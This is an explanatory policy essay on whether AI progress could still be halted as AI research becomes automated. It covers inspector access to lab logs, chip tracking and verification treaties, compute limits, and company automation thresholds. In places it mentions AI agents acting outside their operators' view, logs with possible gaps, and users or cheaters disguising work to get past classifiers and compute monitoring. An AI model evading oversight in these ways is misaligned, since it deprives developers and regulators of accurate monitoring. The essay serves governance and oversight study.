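Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR found that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Its evidence was probably less useful to competitors than evidence about what makes research faster.

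### Reading the logs from inside

Automation could make research easier for someone with access to inspect. Human researchers often have ideas and settle arguments without recording them. Automated researchers work on a company's computers, mostly in a few large data centres, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs of their reasoning and actions. A company can also monitor AI agents continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. With complete logs, an inspector could trace which person or AI system proposed each of last year's experiments, ran it and interpreted the result. That would measure automation far better than a staff survey.

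Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators who are already inside could presumably notice a change much sooner than a team that has to negotiate access first, and this matters more as progress gets faster.

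Outside evaluators with access to a lab's logs would still have far too much to read. Anthropic's own reviewers already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its software flags. Evaluators would need AI systems to search the logs, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. AI agents have also sometimes acted outside their operators' view, so a log that looks complete may have gaps. Access is of little use to people who don't know what to look for, and EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

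For now, the terms of access matter more than these difficulties. Anthropic chose to give METR access and can still require it to redact some sensitive findings. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. How much the public or the government learns will depend on what those auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

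American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, so the government doesn't rely only on what the companies report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly require independent auditors inside some AI companies, or require outside tests before a company starts using a new model internally. Such requirements could let a government know more about automated research than it has ever known about research by people.

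A secret project wouldn't let auditors in. Intelligence agencies can look for such a project today by tracking the relatively few people with the right skills, but a project that used automated researchers would need far fewer skilled people. Automation could make research more visible at companies that admit auditors and harder to find anywhere else.

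## What a halt through control of computing power would take

A project that relies on automated researchers can do without most of its staff, but it still needs chips, so plans for halting AI usually start with hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that governments would need to be able to stop or track the production of new AI chips, find existing ones, gather them where inspectors can watch them, and check what they run. Governments might also have to restrict research that reduces the computing power needed to build AI, because any chips they had missed would otherwise become more dangerous every year.

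### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Governments can count, track, switch off and destroy chips, but they can't do this with ideas, which are free to copy and can't be taken back once published. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors have built on it ever since.

Very few companies make advanced chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. The chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers often use as a unit of computing power, at about $500,000, so individuals rarely own that many. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide.

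The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI requires compute, and predicts that it will need even more as it becomes more capable. Control of chips depends heavily on this assumption, which better algorithms could undermine.

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If chip production had stopped a year ago, governments would now have less than half as much computing power to control.

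The number of AI agents that the world's chips could run has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) attributes most of the increase to newer chips and forecasts slower growth.

### Stopping or tracking new chips

A ban on producing new AI chips may be the easiest step to verify. Barnett and colleagues note that the chips are made in a few dozen advanced factories, which are large, expensive and fragile. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check that these factories had closed, without having to trust one another. Barnett and colleagues think a country might even be able to impose such a ban alone, as a last resort.

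In 2025, they suggested that the chips needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. If so, a production ban could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control over existing chips. Automated research makes such a delay much less likely. Without new chips, companies would struggle to keep training larger models, but AI systems could continue improving software on existing chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's existing chips could run at least millions of expert-level automated researchers. So once AI systems do most of the research, a production ban would help halt AI progress but couldn't halt it alone.

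Governments could also let chip production continue and track the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines production quotas and export controls with a global registry of chips and limits built into the hardware. A chip might stop working after a set number of operations or when its owner's licence expired. They admit that some of this, especially the hardware changes, is not ready to use. The pause button is meant to stop training runs above a certain size, so it could leave automated researchers able to continue with small experiments.

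### Finding the chips that already exist

Large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are, and that locating the rest could take days or weeks. Satellites can detect their electrical substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips this way. To find smaller ones, governments would need sales records from chip and server makers, compulsory registration, inspections, and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

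The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models took in 2025. The bigger a cluster of chips is, the sooner it could break this limit, so the treaty's schedule starts with the biggest clusters:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs for 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
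| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

A government can't rely on registration to find chips whose owners want to hide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone gathered 100,000 of those in one place, they could exceed the treaty's limit in a few hours.

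Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. It also says that they use general-purpose inputs and that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Verification researchers answer that inspectors should look for chips instead of training runs. A satellite can see a building with enough chips to use as much power as a small city.

Controlling computing power is a good way to halt frontier training runs, which need thousands of chips, but a weaker way to halt automated research, which can make progress with far fewer. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a halt, especially once AI systems are good at research. At that point, a secret project still needs chips but no longer needs human experts.

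The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more optimistic. In its scenario, the United States and China follow a strategy called Plan A to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

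That argument supports pacing AI development better than it supports halting it. In *AI 2040*, the monitored projects keep improving for years, so a secret project with 1% of the chips falls further behind. If they halted instead, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them.

### Checking what the chips run

Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as inspectors had access. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

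Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think any one of the six could verify compliance if fully developed, so a cheater would have to get past several at once.

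The sensor method works like a financial audit. A company declares what its chips have been doing and keeps the records. Inspectors rerun a sample of this work on computers that both sides trust and check that they get the same results. They also calculate how much computing the declared work should have taken and compare this with the amount implied by the power readings. If the chips did much more computing than the company declared, the company was hiding some of their work.

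*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead. A device would record the time and a fingerprint of all data going in and out, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later ask the company to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

These methods can expose undeclared work, but inspectors still have to decide whether the declared work is allowed. The fingerprinting proposal explicitly excludes that question, and automated research makes it much harder to answer.

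### Telling research use from customer use

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of recognising training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as giving a data centre's power draw a regular rhythm that ordinary inference (running a finished model) does not. Companies might try to disguise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a training detector against operators who try to fool it, and notes that many proposed compute rules assume such detection is reliable.

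While an automated researcher is thinking about a better algorithm, it reads text and writes text and code, just like an agent fixing a customer's website. Both use the same chips for the same kind of computation, so measuring power use is unlikely to distinguish them. A rule that covers only large training runs would not cover this work, because no model is being trained.

The experiments in automated AI research are easier to catch, because researchers often test an idea by training a small model. If governments banned all new training on monitored chips, automated researchers could still have ideas but couldn't test many of them on those chips. Experiments that need no training, such as tests of more efficient ways to run a finished model, could continue, and small training experiments could move to chips that nobody monitors.

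To catch the thinking as well, inspectors would need to monitor what goes into and comes out of the models. Scher suggests having automated classifiers check prompts, outputs and tool use for signs of banned research. AI companies already use classifiers to catch other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers check everything would be much harder. Users could also disguise their research, much as they now get around other safeguards. And because inference needs relatively few chips, the classifiers would have to cover nearly every cluster in the world.

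Separating a company's internal use from its sales wouldn't solve the problem either, because customers can do AI research too. A start-up could pay for a commercial model and ask it to invent a better training method.

Scher notes that automation gives inspectors one advantage, because constant, intrusive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when it targets AI systems instead of people.

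### Shutting chips down, licensing them or capping research

Governments could avoid having to tell research from other work by shutting down all AI chips. Inspectors would only have to check that the chips were off. Barnett and colleagues consider a complete shutdown one option if world leaders decide to halt AI at the last minute, before better verification is ready. But everyone would lose the AI systems they already use, including those for medicine and safety research.

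A less drastic rule would let chips run only approved models. Scher thinks a list of permitted models would be safer than a list of banned ones, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do AI research. Older, weaker models could get approval, but the best ones probably couldn't, so customers would have to give them up unless governments monitored how people used them. Each chip would also have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record.

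The mildest option is to cap how much compute a company uses for research and leave the rest for serving customers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar measure as a form of pacing. The government would identify the most dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

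A cap on the computing power used for AI research would do the least damage to AI services, but inspectors would need to know which work is research. Any cap above zero would only slow research, and a company could get around a cap of zero by disguising research as customer work. So a government that can't tell what the chips in its territory are running may have to switch off far more of them than it wants to.

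### How better algorithms wear a limit down

Any limit on compute gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same chips. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100 times as much compute as the limit allows, and efficiency grows *f*-fold a year. After *t* years, the capability takes 100/*f*^*t* times the permitted amount, so the limit stops working when *f*^*t* reaches 100:

*t* = ln 100 / ln *f*

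Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of about 3 for *f*, at which the limit lasts 4.2 years. It lasts 2.0 years if *f* is 10 and 1.4 years if *f* is 30. Chan and colleagues use an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year, at which the limit lasts 2.5 years. If automated research made that progress ten times as fast, the limit would last three months.

The draft treaty would limit training to 10^24 operations, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts at 10 to 100 times less than developers used for frontier models in 2025. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, even a hundredfold margin would disappear after about four years, and someone could then train a model as capable as the largest 2025 models within the treaty's limit.

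The limit on unmonitored clusters would also become less effective over time. At the historical rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half years to stay equally strict.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. On a logarithmic scale, a jump of that size would use up more than 40% of a hundredfold margin, with little warning.

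Governments could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise it, using tests that show when a model reaches the same score with less compute. The European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full approval from Parliament. But if *f* were 30, the limit would have to fall by about a quarter every month, and it would soon be within reach of ordinary computers.

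For this reason, Scher and colleagues' treaty also bans research that improves frontier AI. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. One of the most useful would be to have inspectors look for new methods in the code of training runs on monitored chips. A secret project might still discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't then use that algorithm to train a powerful model in a large monitored data centre.

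### How much compute new algorithms need

Control of chips would slow this erosion if researchers needed a lot of compute to invent better algorithms. Peter Barnett tested this on 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was, then worked out whether the research would have been possible under various limits.

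Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could repeat them in about 40 minutes.

Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any operations. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so they can be checked without training a whole model. They can still require a lot of hardware at once. Testing one of the nine, ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

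Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are extremely tight. This probably understates how much limits would slow progress, because the study counts only the experiments in published papers. It leaves out failed attempts, much of the later work needed to show that an idea holds up in larger models, and the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

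The compute used to develop new innovations has also been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, so less severe limits could slow progress. But researchers short of compute would probably use it more sparingly, and might look for different innovations that need less.

Gains in small experiments may also fail to carry over to large models. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues' *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), which found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. Researchers in industry also report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. So a secret project with few chips might find a promising algorithm but be unable to tell whether it works in large models. And if some of the historical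 threefold gain appears only in large training runs, efficiency would improve more slowly for anyone who stayed within a tight limit.

The erosion formula also treats *f* as fixed, but a real halt would take chips away from the automated researchers that make *f* large. If *f* would be 30 without a halt, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce it to about 1.8 by slowing fully automated research about sixfold. A hundredfold margin would then last about eight years instead of 1.4.

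The same calculation gives a rough idea of the danger from hidden chips. Suppose that *f* is 30 at a company that uses a tenth of the world's AI chips for research, and that a secret project has the 1% of chips that inspectors missed. The project has a tenth as much compute as the company, so it would also take about eight years to eliminate a hundredfold margin. It would first need a model that can do the research, probably a stolen copy. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could keep out a well-resourced state.

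A research ban would slow the erosion further. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If *f* was 3 before the ban, and progress fell only with the square root of effort, the margin would last between 13 and 42 years. (Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends on whether people believe they would be caught.)

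People who favour a long delay disagree about whether to focus on chips or algorithms. *AI 2040* lets the world keep building data centres but holds back algorithmic progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue slowly, and thinks that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another objects that the plan would still let researchers share their discoveries, and expects one of them to find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. If so, control of chips can delay dangerous AI but can't be relied on to prevent it.

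### How long it would take to prepare

Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for each step in 2025:

| Step | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or track new chips | Watching for new factories; verifiably closing existing ones | Inspecting factories; controlling their equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
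| Find and gather existing chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Check what they run | Controls on whole data centres, such as kill switches | Chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently | Monitoring through software or features built into chips |
| Restrict research | Keeping track of key researchers; telling AI models not to help | Defining the banned research; monitoring researchers' computers | AI systems that audit AI developers |

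Scher and colleagues think secure controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips would take another one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of *AI 2040*, gives a shorter estimate of one to two years for developing verification technology. The cost seems manageable. According to the interview summary, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

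These estimates are for technology that mostly doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Fist and colleagues want the US government and industry to start building test sites and one fully verifiable data centre now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) argues that early research of this kind would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

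A crude halt would need much less preparation. If the governments that control the big data centres agreed to it, they could send inspectors to the sites they already know about and cut the power, without any new technology. The years of work are needed for a halt that lets people keep using AI, or one that rivals can trust for a long time.

Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI after someone has built it would take far more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all". For chips in known data centres, the evidence supports only the claim about invasive measures. Automated research makes a selective halt harder to verify, but the chips can still be switched off. Hidden chips are a more serious threat, because a small number could become enough for a secret project if capable models leaked and algorithms kept improving. Even then, the project might need years to catch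 up, which would give inspectors time to find it.

The milder kinds of halt may not be ready in time. Even if governments began serious work on verification now and it took only one to two years, they would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Companies expect to be running AI research without people by about then.

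## Which level of automation would count as crossing the line

Several levels of automation could count as the line, and the most extreme is AI research done without any people. A halt might become infeasible well before that level, or might still be feasible after it. AI companies and forecasters have defined the lower levels mostly to put dates on their predictions or to decide when a company needs stronger safeguards, so their definitions don't establish whether a halt is still possible.

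### Shares of the work and levels of skill

The lowest candidate threshold is AI writing most of the code. Anthropic measures this by lines merged into production, and AI was writing well over half of them by May 2026.

A higher bar would require AI to lead more than half of the research. Epoch AI uses "lead" to mean that a person only supervises. Anthropic's figure for August was about 26%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, defines its milestones by level of skill instead of the share of work automated. Its "superhuman coder" can do the job of the best human coder at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Its "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for the job of the best human researcher, which includes deciding what to try next. Both milestones describe what a system could do, so a company might have a superhuman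 coder and still keep people writing code, out of caution or habit.

### The companies' own thresholds

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that could replace their researchers. Google DeepMind's threshold is a system that can fully automate a Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Anthropic's is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's threshold might require much less automation, because a company could automate one team while its other teams still depended on people.

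Comparable cost is a sensible condition for predicting when a company will replace its researchers, but it doesn't show whether they could still stop the research. If they all walked out, the company might pay five times as much for AI to do their work. The slowest rate that Chan and colleagues cite for the fall in the price of running a model at a given level of ability is ninefold a year. At that rate, a fivefold difference in cost disappears in about nine months, so researchers could lose their leverage some months before these thresholds are reached.

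Anthropic can also meet its threshold through faster progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy:

- Anthropic observes or expects a year of progress to bring as much as two years would at the baseline rate.
- That pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
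- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

OpenAI's threshold is fully automated AI research. One indicator is that improvements from one model generation to the next consistently take a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at that point until it has defined adequate safeguards and security controls. This is one of the few thresholds that require a halt, but its wording may change because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

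Even a doubling, which is well below OpenAI's fivefold pace, may take a great deal of automation. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If each used to supply half, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total on its own, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If labour and compute matter equally in the search for better software, improving it three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

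Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up is 4-fold to 9-fold at the start of the acceleration and rises to perhaps 10-fold after several months, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The 10-fold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls, which makes their figure less puzzling. But Cotra says the estimate is very uncertain, and Tadepalli argues that it would be lower if Anthropic had also given its researchers more compute for experiments.

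Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't necessarily make researchers dispensable. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. If half of them left, the company would still lose half its research labour.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for faster progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

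According to Zinner's comparison of the versions, the statement came after two weeks of changes to the same passage. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, Anthropic kept the admission, announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded it.

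One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about one model.

Others had already disagreed about the observed pace. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had now crossed it.

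A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores lag behind research. They show how fast it was going when a company developed the models, which may be months ago, so a company that waits for the scores to prove a faster trend will react late. But the public has no way to check this forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

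Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping. Zinner describes plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than bug-bounty participants do. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

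Anthropic could clearly still have stopped its research on 10 November, because people were leading most of the work and the company controlled its own chips. So the threshold is at best an early warning, and meeting it is not evidence that a halt is no longer feasible.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Full recursive self-improvement is the highest candidate level of automation, but people define the term very differently. Anthropic uses it strictly, to mean an AI system that builds its own successor, while *From AGI to ASI* applies it to any process in which AI helps with AI research and the resulting systems help even more. By the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has probably begun.

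*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) falls between these. It uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" only for AI systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and carrying out successive improvements, with limited human direction. Anyone using the term should therefore specify how much people are involved and at which points. It also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work isn't enough to show a loop, because in a loop the improvements from one round have to help produce the next.

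In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers proposed five levels of recursive self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI summarises them:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

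The levels measure who controls the improvement, not how fast it goes or how much it achieves. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level and put 5.9% at level 5, although sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an unsolved problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which develops reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its own method at the first three levels. Such work has no obvious bearing on whether anyone could halt frontier AI.

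At level 5, people can still set the goals, protect the tests, decide what resources the system gets and veto releases. A level 5 system that needed a person's permission for every training run would be easier to stop than a level 2 system with unlimited access to chips.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on where to draw this line. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but not on what kind. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the more basic problem of distinguishing recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

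### Testing the candidates

A level of automation should count as crossing the line only if it produces the conditions that the claim describes. The tests for each candidate level are whether research would continue if the human staff left, whether progress would be too fast for even the quickest available means of stopping it, and whether outsiders could notice in time to act.

Progress outruns a halt if AI improves so much before the halt takes effect that the planned measures no longer work. A power cut or OpenAI's 35-second stop would take effect too quickly for that to happen, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives countries 120 days to put their chips into declared facilities. If AI progressed twice as fast as before, it would advance as much in that time as it previously did in eight months, or in 20 months if the pace were five times as fast.

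| Candidate | Would research continue without the staff? | Would progress outrun a halt? | Could outsiders tell in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | No, if people still choose and judge the experiments | No sign of it so far | Yes, if the company publishes the share |
| AI leads most of the research | Some of it, for a while | Depends on the work left to people | Only if the company reports it accurately |
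| AI matches the best coders | No, if people still choose and judge the experiments | Unlikely from coding alone | Partly, by testing released models |
| AI matches the best researchers | Yes, with enough chips | Probably, if the law or treaty isn't ready | Probably late, because companies use new models internally first |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Not necessarily | Only a slow halt | Only with inside data, or months late |
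| Progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | Probably | Probably, if the law or treaty isn't ready | Yes from new releases, but late |
| AI can replace a research team or the whole research staff | Yes, for the work it can replace | Depends how many copies the company runs | Only with inside access |
| Full recursive self-improvement | Yes, by definition | Depends on the pace | Only with inside access |

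These answers are judgments, and several could change with the details. The clearest break is between matching the best coders and matching the best researchers. Even a perfect coder needs someone to decide what to build, but a system that matches the best researchers can also make that decision. If any single level of automation leaves people unable to halt AI progress, it is probably matching the best researchers.

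Full recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee that progress would be too fast to stop. If the returns to research effort are below 1, progress at a fully automated lab could start fast and then slow down. The technicians who keep the power and cooling running could also stop the lab, but only through their control of the chips, which a government could use without their help.

No candidate level of automation meets the claim's requirements in all three columns by definition alone. A halt is infeasible only if the company also has plenty of chips and little outside oversight, and the people who want a halt are unprepared.

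### Two companies with the same share of code

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest candidate to measure, but it is the worst marker of the line because two companies can have the same share and differ in all three respects.

Amdahl's law shows how far apart their speeds could be. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the original work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

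1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

At two hypothetical companies, AI writes 95% of the code and makes coding 20 times as fast. Coding used to take 40% of the research time at both.

At the first company, people still do everything else. With *p* at 0.4, research goes only 1.6 times as fast. If the staff left, nobody would choose the next experiment, so the research would soon stop. Outside evaluators working in the company's offices would also notice if its researchers began handing over more of their decisions.

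At the second company, AI also designs the experiments, runs them and interprets the results, all 20 times as fast as people did. People still do 5% of the original work, mostly approvals that company policy requires, so *p* is 0.95 and research goes about 10 times as fast. If the staff left, managers could drop the approvals and continue the research. The company doesn't admit evaluators, and the only figure it publishes is the share of its code that AI writes.

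An outsider would see 95% in both cases. But if a regulator took 15 days to learn of an incident, the first company would by then have made progress that used to take 24 days, and the second would have made progress that used to take about five months.

The approvals that make up the second company's last 5% take up just over half of the remaining time, so dropping them would slightly more than double the pace again, to about 21 times the original, without changing the share of code. If that 5% were instead judgment that no AI system could supply, it would be a bottleneck, and the people who supplied it could stop everything. The share of work that AI leads is a better measure than the share of code because it covers the whole research process, but it has the same weakness as it approaches 100%.

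Anthropic has run into similar bottlenecks outside coding. Its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill. If so, two companies with the same models could reach very different levels of automation.

### Why there may be no single line

Automation can also advance quickly at one company and not at others. Willison (2026) discusses a chart showing that daily spending on AI per researcher rose from around $150 in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model could raise spending without automating more of the work. Still, a company with a strong unreleased model could move well ahead of its competitors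 in a few weeks, and a halt might then come too late for that company even if it would still work at most others.

The line also depends on who wants to halt progress. Suppose a halt would no longer work once AI has improved by another *M* years' worth of progress at today's rate, perhaps because a small hidden cluster would then be enough to continue. If the pace is steady, a company or government that needs *D* years to notice, decide and act can succeed only if progress is slower than *M*/*D* times today's rate.

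Nobody knows *M*, but taking it to be two years shows how much *D* matters:

- A company whose managers can stop its own research within a week could do so at up to about 100 times today's pace.
- A government with the law and inspectors ready, which needs three months, could do so at up to 8 times today's pace.
- A government that starts with nothing and needs two years would already be at its limit today.
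- Rival states that need 20 years to build an arms-control regime would need progress to be ten times slower than it is now.

These cases differ in what they would stop as well as how fast. A company can easily halt its own research, but its competitors would continue. The unprepared government could halt research much sooner by cutting the power to its data centres, if it were willing to lose the AI services people use. So the level of automation that counts as crossing the line depends on whether the halt is selective or complete, and whether it is national or international.

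Preparation can greatly raise the level of automation at which a government could still halt AI progress. If a government cut its response time from two years to three months, it could halt progress at up to 8 times today's pace, instead of only up to today's pace. That reduction could matter more than whether AI leads 40% or 60% of the research.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could apply however a company did its research. It wouldn't help anyone decide when research had become too automated to stop, but a company approaching the limit quickly would have less time to stop before exceeding it.

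### Taking AI back out of research

A company that had crossed the line might be able to go back by having people do the research again. It could stop its staff from using its best models for AI development, or let them use only weaker models from a year or two earlier.

Removing AI from research could slow progress a great deal. If Cotra is right that AI multiplies research labour about tenfold, removing it would cut the rate of software progress to about a third, assuming that labour and compute matter equally and compute stays the same. Progress might be slower than before AI began to help, because the easier ideas would already have been found. Researchers would also regain some leverage, since the company would need them again.

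People might find it hard to take the work back from AI. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they hadn't written any code in about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". After a few years of automated research, a company might have few people who could run a training job without AI, and a codebase that nobody fully understood. This would help someone who wants a halt, since research would slow even more, but it would be a problem for a company trying to keep its existing systems safe in the meantime.

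The money committed to compute would make companies reluctant to take AI out of their research. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of that compute will serve customers, but a company that took AI out of its research would still have to pay for the chips it had meant to use there.

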